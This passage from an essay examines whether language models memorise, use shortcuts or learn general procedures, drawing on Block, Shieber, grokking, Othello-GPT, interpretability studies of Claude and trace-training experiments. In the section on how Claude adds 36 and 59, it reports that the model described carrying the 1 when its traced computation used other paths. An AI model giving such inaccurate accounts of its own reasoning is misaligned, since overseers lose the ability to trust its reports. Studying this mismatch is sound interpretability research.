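The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of memorising in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three, and so on. Its replies are as sensible as Aunt Bertha's, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says.

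Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, and he denies that he is just redefining "intelligent". In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and simply passes each one's moves to the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but once we know his method we stop treating them as evidence that he is good at chess. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

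Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. There are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what "intelligence" means. This is fair for his purpose, but a language model has to fit inside a computer, so it can't store every possible conversation.

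The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's logical point and works out how much conversation such a table could cover. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber 2006), he assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word, so each added word multiplies the number of possible remarks by about 32. Even if the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, 10⁸⁰ times his physical estimate, the table could cover only about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates that a table filling a ball one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds.

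A machine might still get through one conversation by luck, so Shieber asks for many, chosen at random. If a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in more than 750 of 1,000 random ones is about 1 in 10²⁷.

In arithmetic, a short procedure can take the place of a huge table. There are 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to 20 digits, so a table of their sums needs 10⁴⁰ entries. Column addition needs only 200, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, because you use the same entries in every column. For example, with 7, 8 and a carry of 1, you write 6 and carry 1.

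*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) mentions an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token had been a different sum, they would have covered fewer than one in 10²⁶ of the table's entries. A system that reliably adds 20-digit numbers must therefore use something much more compact than the table. If it uses column addition, its carries are intermediate states of the kind the process standard requires. It still relies on memory for the 200 entries, as people do.

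### The shortest description of the examples

A learner sees only examples, and both a table and a rule can fit them. One way to choose between the two is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) explains that the principle treats learning as compression, because any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. A one-line program can print "0001" 2,500 times. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A random string of the same length with four times as many 0s as 1s is in between, compressible to about 7,200 bits using only the frequencies.

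In its simplest version, the principle selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D using H. If H assigns probabilities to the data, L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H), which is the pretraining loss in bits, summed over all tokens instead of averaged.

The sum of two 20-digit numbers takes about 67 bits to write down, so a table of n sums takes at least 67n bits. The 200 entries of column addition take about 5 bits each. If the instructions for moving from column to column take another 1,000 bits, an invented figure, the whole method takes 2,000. Both hypotheses fit the examples perfectly, so L(D | H) is zero for each. The table is shorter for 10 examples, at 670 bits, but for 1,000 examples it takes 67,000 bits, while column addition still takes 2,000. Grünwald warns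 that L(H) depends on the code used to describe hypotheses. A different code would change the number of examples at which column addition becomes shorter, here about 30, but the table would still be longer given enough examples.

Gradient descent, however, minimises only the second term of this sum, so a table that fits the data would satisfy the training objective completely. Something else has to keep L(H) small, such as a shortage of storage or a tendency of networks to find simple solutions first.

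Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found signs of such a tendency in small networks of the type that language models use. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of imaginary urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. It could either memorise the contents of every urn and work out which one it was seeing, or count the kinds of ball drawn so far, which also works for a new urn. The networks behaved like memorisers when there were few urns and like counters when there were many. With intermediate numbers, they behaved like counters at first and like memorisers after more training.

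Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a formula for the odds of memorising over counting:

log odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training sequences, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α, and a third inside C, come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the advantage of memorising, so the simpler rule prevails. As N grows, the advantage can exceed the penalty, though with enough urns this takes a very long time. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs in this experiment and in two others.

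These were tiny networks on artificial tasks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that researchers still debate whether a preference for short descriptions explains the success of networks large enough to memorise their training data. Their results support a connection. They measured how many extra bits are needed to describe the data when a network has to predict each batch before training on it. On two standard image datasets, this number closely tracked how much worse the network did on new images than on its training images.

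### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

A system that copies human text can need as much understanding as the people who wrote it, or more. In an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, each line of a list contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", the author picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A predictor that has seen only 8633 has to factorise it to know that 89 comes next. It can then get 97 by division.

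Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. A doctor's report says that on the third day a patient became confused and began to tremble, and that the patient's blood ammonia level was… The doctor can copy down the laboratory result, but the predictor has to infer it from the rest of the report. The predictor gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal" 20 per cent, and the next word is "normal".

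AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* varies the example with a disease new to medicine. When bat farmers fall ill, doctors can record their symptoms without understanding them, but a predictor would do better if it had a theory of the disease.

These examples show how predicting text differs from imitating it. An imitator could write a convincing report with either "elevated" or "normal". But pretraining scores a network on how well it predicts the word in this particular report, and that word depends on the patient's blood.

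But setting a learner a harder task does not ensure that it will succeed. Nobody knows a practical way to factorise the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, and a network trained to predict the factors would spread its probability over plausible numbers. It could do the same with the medical reports. Suppose that in reports like this one the word is "elevated" 70 per cent of the time, "normal" 20 per cent and a third word 10 per cent. A predictor that always gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.80 on the word. One that uses the patient's history to give the right word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. So using the history can reduce the loss, provided that it contains the relevant information. Even then, the network might achieve most of the reduction by learning that "elevated" often follows a mention of liver disease, without learning what the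 liver does.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a very small model might learn only medical-sounding gibberish. They point out that programs that choose each word by how often it follows the previous two or three also produce gibberish, such as imitation Jane Austen, and that language models do not sound like this. The comparison rules out the idea that language models rely only on such simple word frequencies, but they could still be using more sophisticated shortcuts that fall short of reasoning.

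### When a shortcut is enough

Block also thought that a machine could perhaps do without the enormous table. People in an hour-long test would misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine might match most of them with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks. He was thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, about 200 lines long, which plays a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It might respond to "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

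Weizenbaum's program takes up almost no storage, so Shieber's calculation does not count against it. Shieber also has to assume that no compact set of tricks could handle whatever a judge might say. Weizenbaum's tricks certainly could not, since the program rarely fooled anyone for long who was trying to test it. It is harder to say whether a much larger set could, and Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about a similar question.

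The description length principle does not always favour the true rule either. Grünwald notes that the total is typically smallest for a hypothesis that is fairly simple and fits well but not perfectly. Suppose the true rule takes 10,000 bits and makes no errors, while a shortcut takes 500 bits and is right 99 per cent of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors might take 0.1 bits per example on average. For 10,000 examples, the shortcut and its corrections take 1,500 bits, far fewer than the rule. For a million examples they take 100,500 bits, so the rule gives the shorter description. A learner that sees a kind of problem only 10,000 times may therefore gain nothing by going beyond the shortcut.

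Rare problems also contribute little to the average loss, which counts each problem in proportion to its frequency. Suppose a line from Yudkowsky's list appears once in a million tokens and failing to factorise the number adds 10 units of loss. Learning to factorise would lower the average by 0.00001. Improving by 0.01 on a word that makes up one per cent of all text would lower it by 0.0001, ten times as much. A network with limited capacity would therefore reduce its loss more by improving on the common word. Still, 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 million such lines, so a large enough network might eventually learn to factorise the numbers.

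AGI Friday gives an example of what a learner may do in the meantime. An old version of Meta's model Llama was asked how many faces each half of a cube has when you cut it in two, and it answered three. The correct answer is six if the cut is parallel to a face. Halving the number works for coins, slices of cake and most other things that people halve in writing, so the habit would seldom have led the model to a wrong answer. According to AGI Friday, current models get the question right. That may be because they represent the cut spatially in some way, or because they were trained on more puzzles like it.

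Training a network to predict can lead it to learn a table of memorised answers, a shortcut or the true rule, and researchers have found networks using each of them. Four conditions affect which one a network learns.

### How varied the tests are

A table of one-digit sums needs only 100 entries, half as many as column addition needs, but a table of two-digit sums needs 10,000. Varied sums also expose shortcuts. A learner that adds each column but ignores the carries gets 55 per cent of one-digit sums right, 30 per cent of two-digit sums, and about six in a million 20-digit sums.

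The variety has to be of the right kind. A million different sums would not expose this learner if none involved a carry, and a thousand textbooks may contain a thousand wordings of the same proof. A good test would use many problems that share a method but not a solution. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a sharp effect of this kind in a simplified learner. With 10 training tasks, the learner got worse at new tasks as training continued, but with 100 it kept improving.

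### How strictly someone checks the outputs

Suppose a checker accepts any sum within one per cent of the right answer. A learner asked to add two 20-digit numbers can then pass by adding the first three digits of each and filling the other 17 places at random. An exact checker would accept such an answer less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so the learner would have to work out every column.

Pretraining scores a model on predicting the author's exact words, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A reader who approves of proofs that look right is more like the checker with the one per cent margin, so there is reason to expect problems when models are rewarded for approval.

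### How cheap it is to fake the answer

About one in 45 20-digit numbers is prime, so a learner that always answers "no" when asked whether such a number is prime is right about 98 per cent of the time. A learner that gave the same answer to every 20-digit sum would almost never be right.

An examiner could make half of the numbers prime, so that always answering "no" would be right only 50 per cent of the time. But the learner could then answer "no" if the last digit is even or 5 and "yes" otherwise, and be right about 80 per cent of the time. Asking for the factors of the non-prime numbers would be safer, because the examiner can multiply them to check and no simple guess will produce them. Similarly, a verdict on whether a theorem is true is much easier to fake than a proof that survives checking.

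### How much the learner can store

Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which can only be memorised, and estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 10,000 parameters could hold about 540 of the 20-digit sums, and one with 8 billion could hold about 430 million. If both were trained repeatedly on the same million sums, the larger one could memorise them all, while the smaller one would need a rule or a shortcut to do well. But a learner can also be too small to hold the rule, since one with room for only 500 bits could not store the 2,000 bits of column addition.

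The experiments are consistent with this. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, then memorised less of them and relied more on general patterns. These patterns could be shortcuts as well as rules. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks, which have more parameters, were more likely to memorise their urns.

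At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text takes up about 7,000 gigabytes. Even compressed to one bit per character, an eighth of its usual size, the text would be some 240 times too large to fit, so the model cannot have memorised all of it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the capacity of the networks it studies lower, at about 0.8 bits per parameter. Even at that rate, the model could hold about four million 300-word pages of compressed text if it stored nothing else, so it could easily have memorised the standard proofs in every mathematics textbook.

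## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Varied problems and limited storage make memorising less likely, but researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out what it has learned. They can read every weight and every number the network computes on the way to its output. There may be billions of these numbers, though, and none is labelled.

### Reading a state and changing it

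A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" may be tracking that the subject is plural. To check, researchers record the values one layer produces for many sentences and train a probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer carries that information.

A model might not use the information that researchers find in a layer. A mechanic can tell roughly how fast a car is going from the sound of its engine, but muffling the sound doesn't slow the car down. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers erase it from the layer, or overwrite it with the state from another sentence, and see what the model writes next. If the model now gets the verb wrong and the rest of its grammar is unaffected, it was relying on the information. Millière and Buckner report that in a 2022 study,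 erasing information about grammatical number made models worse at matching verbs to subjects.

They also describe a test that uses the model's mistakes. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe reads "plural" from its internal state, and changing that state to "singular" corrects the verb. Then the model probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject as plural. The same test is useful for reasoning, since someone who reasons well from a false premise will reach the conclusion that follows from it.

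Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes failed on negated sentences, which shows that reading a network's internal states can mislead when used alone. The process standard requires that the intermediate states produce the conclusion, and only an intervention tests this directly.

### A network that learned trigonometry

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. In 2022 researchers reported that small networks trained on tasks of this kind could memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, start getting new ones right. This is called grokking.

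A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It was a transformer, the type of network that language models use, but with only one layer. They trained it to predict the sum of two numbers as a single token, using 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800. The network soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it became nearly perfect on the others too.

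The method it had learned is not one that people use for sums. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the angle wa, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

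cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The network computes these scores at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the weighted scores. A single frequency would leave near-ties. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, scores 1 at frequency 14, but 45 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 45 scores only −0.99, so its total is well below that of 37.

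Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output. It fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions worse. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle stage closely followed simple trigonometric formulas, and that replacing those neurons with the formulas did not change accuracy.

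They could then trace how the method had developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built the trigonometric method, although its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Removing the five frequencies now made it worse on the training pairs, so it must have begun to use them. It lost the memorised answers only after that, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped as it did. Anyone who tested it on new sums at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, when most of the general method was already in place.

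The networks made the switch only when training included weight decay, a common technique that pulls all the weights towards zero, or some similar restraint. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do.

A network trained with reward only for the right final token learned to compute intermediate states from which the answer follows. It passes Shea's test of generality within its small domain, because it treats every pair of numbers in the same way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could object that points on a circle are nothing like sentences. A sceptic about language models could add that few networks are trained under such simple conditions. Here every example was correct, there was nothing else to learn, and an answer that merely looked plausible received no reward.

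The result does not seem limited to one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images by removing noise, trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. The model also showed grokking, turned its inputs into periodic features, and combined them using trigonometric identities.

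Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer network trained on ordinary addition handled the digits in parallel streams and used different procedures for different positions. It also had a high loss on a rare kind of sum. A network can therefore learn a method that gives the right answer to nearly every sum, and a test on random sums might miss the exceptions.

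### Othello boards and planetary orbits

In the board game Othello, players place discs on a grid and turn over the discs they trap. A list of moves records where each disc was placed but not which discs changed colour, so anyone using the list to find the next legal moves has to work out the position. In 2023 researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists, without giving it the board or the rules.

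Researchers could nevertheless use probes to read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers so that one square held a disc of the other colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner take this as strong evidence that the network had a model of the game in a minimal sense, meaning an internal structure that mirrors the board and that the network's predictions depend on.

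Work from 2024 suggests that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single compact procedure. These heuristics are a large collection of narrow rules that each cover some situations and sometimes conflict, but their combined result is usually right. The network still has the kind of intermediate state that the process standard requires, but there is no evidence that it tries out sequences of future moves on its internal board, as a player does when planning.

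A patchwork can predict very well, as an experiment on orbits shows. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, published in 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did so accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says that the force is

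F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formulas they recovered looked nothing like this, and they varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

A planet keeps to nearly the same ellipse, so a network can predict its next position by continuing the curve, without representing a force. Kepler described the ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The network learned a rule that was good enough for its training task, but it failed on a new task that required Newton's law. The experiment shows only that the network did not draw on that law when it learned the second task. The network might still represent the law in some form that a little further training doesn't bring out, but its accurate predictions are no reason to think it does.

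### Intermediate steps in Claude

These networks were each trained on one narrow task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme, such as Texas. The researchers traced how these features influenced one another, then checked the result by intervening in Claude itself.

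In one test, Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by using a learned association between Dallas and Austin. The tracing suggested that it did both at once.

The interventions supported the two-step explanation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that lead it to name a capital left the Texas features active, but Claude then completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

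A reasoner should behave this way if someone changes her intermediate conclusion and nothing else. A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this behavior. The reasoning has only two steps, and each is a remembered fact, but the experiment shows that Claude can connect two such facts through a state that represents what they have in common.

Another experiment examined whether Claude plans ahead when writing poetry. When asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different final word into 25 poems, and in 70 per cent of cases Claude wrote a line that led up to that word. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Even so, a model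 that produces one token at a time can prepare for a token several words ahead.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the line-break study that Alexander describes, looks at the same model. In its main example, the text has lines of at most 50 characters. Claude has reached character 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the right prediction is a line break. Claude estimates how many characters remain, compares that with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a break if the word doesn't fit.

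The study also shows why a successful probe can mislead. A simple probe that assumes the count lies along a straight line predicts it almost perfectly, even though the network represents the count on the coiled curve. Interventions confirmed that the curve affects Claude's predictions. When the researchers erased the six dimensions that contain it, the predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. When they inserted the state for a different count, Claude's prediction of whether to break the line changed.

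Claude estimates the number of characters since the last line break instead of counting them one by one. It multiplies the number of tokens by their average length, about four characters, and adjusts for long and short tokens. This is a real procedure, but parts of it suit the training text and can fail elsewhere. In records of changes to computer code, for example, the characters "@@" mark a point from which a new count may start. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, parts of the network that normally refer back to the previous line break also referred to the "@@", which disrupted the prediction of the next break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones came mainly from code.

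### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest case of a mixed method is simple addition. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59.

The first path roughly estimates the size of the sum. Some features respond to numbers near 36 and others to numbers near 60, and together they activate a feature for sums near 92. The second path deals only with the last digits. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. The estimate can be off by up to four and the last digit will still identify the sum, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

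When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how Claude computed the sum in this longer exchange and found the same two paths as before. They had found no sign of the carrying that Claude described.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by reproducing explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through adjustments that improved its answers. In Schwitzgebel and Pober's terms, the explanation looks like mimicry. A person who says she carried the 1 normally did, but Claude writes this because people do. The two paths do account for the answer, 95, so a model can apparently calculate a sum and then mimic a human explanation of how it did so.

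People are often wrong about their own minds as well, but an adult who works out 36 + 59 by carrying can usually tell you so, and a teacher would be puzzled by a pupil who described carrying and had never done it. (Whether the long traces of reasoning models are any more accurate is the subject of other experiments.)

Under the success standard, we should judge Claude's addition by whether it reliably gets new sums right, regardless of its method or its false explanation. Two-digit sums are a poor test of this because a large model could store all 10,000 of them.

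The method is odd, but it meets the process standard better than that suggests. "The sum is within four of 92" and "the sum ends in 5" together entail that the sum is 95. Claude has an internal state corresponding to each of these facts, and the two states together produce the answer. The lower-level components are closer to a table, but so is a person's knowledge that 6 + 9 = 15. It is less clear how general the method is. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but knowing only the rough size and last digit of a 20-digit sum would leave most of its digits undetermined, so Claude would need additional paths to compute them.

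Parts of the addition mechanism are also active outside written sums, which is better evidence of generality. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active when Claude reads a table of astronomical observations in which a period begins at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which Claude predicts. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998. The citation contains no written sum, so a learner that had only stored the answers to written sums would not be expected to add here.

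The evidence is least encouraging on the taking standard, because the carried 1, which Claude cites as support, played no part in producing the answer. We therefore can't establish a taking by asking Claude for its reasons. Claude might still meet Boghossian's condition, since he allows takings to be tacit, and a tacit taking might concern the two paths. On Broome's account, we would want to know whether Claude would check the answer and give it up if the check failed, which tracing a single sum doesn't show.

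Other models also seem to do arithmetic by combining partial clues. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, from 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for simple sums in several language models. Each important neuron responded to a pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron produced the answer, but their combined effect accounted for most of the models' accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a robust algorithm. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", as did the researchers who studied Othello-GPT.

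Such results do not clearly favour either sceptics or their opponents. A sceptic will say that a collection of narrow rules is what she meant by a shortcut. Her opponent can answer that if the rules were chosen and combined to cover every case, they would amount to a general procedure, just as 200 small facts and an instruction for carrying amount to addition. The test is whether the combined rules still work outside the range of the training examples.

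### From small networks to large ones

Nanda and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result. Their network used one mechanism to solve one simple task, and understanding it still took a great deal of manual work. Large models have many more mechanisms and perform much harder tasks.

Some of what researchers found in the small network also appears in a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, Llama finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It represents these numbers by positions on circles, much as the small network does. It also seems to use the same internal mechanism for several other tasks that resemble addition, which is the kind of reuse Shea's test is meant to detect. Training on general text need not produce a separate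 method for months if the network can reuse one for numbers.

Other findings may not carry over as easily from one model to another. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested several openly available models on the line-break task and found that size alone does not determine how well a model does it. So one can't assume that a larger model has a smaller one's procedure, or a better version of it.

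Some evidence suggests that larger models use more general representations. Lindsey and colleagues gave two models the same passages in English, French and Chinese. Translations of a passage activated more of the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model, especially when the two languages use different scripts. The researchers also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language. The operation is therefore separate from the language in which Haiku carries it out.

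Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which a transformer learned to follow chains of variables in short programs, for example to find the value of z when z = y, y = x and x = 5. It began with shallow rules of thumb and ended with a mechanism that worked whatever the variables and values were. But the network had learned nothing about the world that could interfere with that mechanism. A rule's independence from everything else the model has learned is the hardest thing to carry over to models that do have such knowledge.

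In a 2025 study, language models had a general mechanism for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network could override it when a valid conclusion was false. Given that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds, such a model might fail to conclude that penguins can fly. Psychologists have known for decades that people make the same kind of mistake. A model can thus contain a rule of inference without always following it, so finding the rule in the network does not show how often it determines the answer.

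We also don't know how typical the published cases are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the examples they present are successes, and that even in these they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Gilestro argues that discoveries of world models and algorithms inside networks make it harder to dismiss language models as mere mimics. These discoveries rule out the view that such models only store and repeat text. They are much easier to reconcile with Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", since many of the same studies found lookup tables, associations and rules of thumb working alongside the general procedures.

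Most of these experiments also explain how a network chooses a single token, but a proof may contain thousands. Even if the network took sound intermediate steps in choosing each token, the written argument would be coherent reasoning only if the network also made proper use of the earlier tokens when choosing later ones.

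## Experiments that train models on the appearance of reasoning

Researchers who control a model's training can test the sceptic's suspicion more directly. They choose a feature of good answers, train the model to copy it or reward the model for producing it, and then check whether the model also becomes more accurate.

### Copying a stronger model's style

When ChatGPT was new, some developers fine-tuned small, openly available models on its answers and announced that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online, along with other samples of its answers, and trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to reproduce them. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which,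 and rated roughly 70 per cent of the copies' answers as equal or better.

However, the copies did no better on standard tests of knowledge and programming than they had before the training, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did. Its account of the differences was entirely wrong, but crowd workers who didn't know the subject were unlikely to notice.

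Gudibande and colleagues then found that training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help but using a larger base model did, so the copies' weaknesses were not simply due to too few examples. When the training answers all concerned the kind of factual question used in one of the tests, however, accuracy on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Imitation can therefore transmit more than style if the examples cover the kind of question being tested.

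This result best fits the mimicry argument, but the imitating models mainly lacked knowledge, and nobody can work out an unfamiliar fact by reasoning. The training text also consisted mostly of finished answers, which give a model less to learn from than long reasoning traces do.

### Copying traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for mathematics and programming problems. Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent. It did nearly as well when the researchers adjusted only fewer than 5 per cent of its parameters.

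To find out what the model had learned, the researchers took 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and trained on the damaged traces. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
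| 70 per cent of the digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All the digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All the steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All the steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |

The large differences in the table are more informative than the small ones, because AIME has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. A model that learns almost as much from traces full of arithmetic errors cannot be learning arithmetic from them, so it must have learned it in pretraining. The model also improves when trained on traces with wrong answers, so it doesn't benefit only from seeing correct results, though those traces may still contain mostly good steps. The improvement also doesn't depend on the words "wait" or "but", which some people had suspected of triggering it.

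Shuffling the sentences removed the whole benefit, even though it changed only their order. Deleting two thirds of the steps gave the model the appearance of reasoning without improving its performance. It used words of reflection 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5, a little below where it had started.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces matters and the content doesn't. Structure here includes which step depends on which, and when to check a result or abandon an approach, so it is more than the appearance of reasoning. A sceptic can fairly say that the model already had most of the necessary skills and learned from the traces how to combine them.

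Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers but not the validity of the reasoning traces, which is very hard to judge when a trace runs to many pages of ordinary English. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on mazes, where a program can check every step. Kambhampati, who leads the group, attributes the success of reasoning models to approximate retrieval.

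Their traces came from A\*, a standard method of finding the shortest route. For each square n that it reaches, A\* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the goal. If a square is four steps from the start and the goal is three columns and two rows away, f is 4 + 5 = 9. A\* always explores next from the square with the lowest f. The trace lists every square as A\* first considers it and again as A\* finishes with it.

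The networks had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. A network trained only on the mazes and their solutions solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes of the same kind. One that also learned to write an A\* trace before its answer solved 79.9 per cent. For a third network, the researchers swapped the traces so that each maze came with another maze's trace. This network solved 83.3 per cent, although none of the traces it wrote before its correct answers was valid for the maze it was solving. The researchers repeated the comparison with separate networks trained and tested on another kind of maze, with loops and open spaces. The network with swapped traces solved 89.1 per cent of these, and the one with correct traces solved only 56.2 per cent.

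Swapping keeps the form of a trace but breaks its connection to the maze. The result therefore shows that working out the route in writing cannot be the only way such traces help. They did help somehow, because the network without them failed on nine out of ten mazes.

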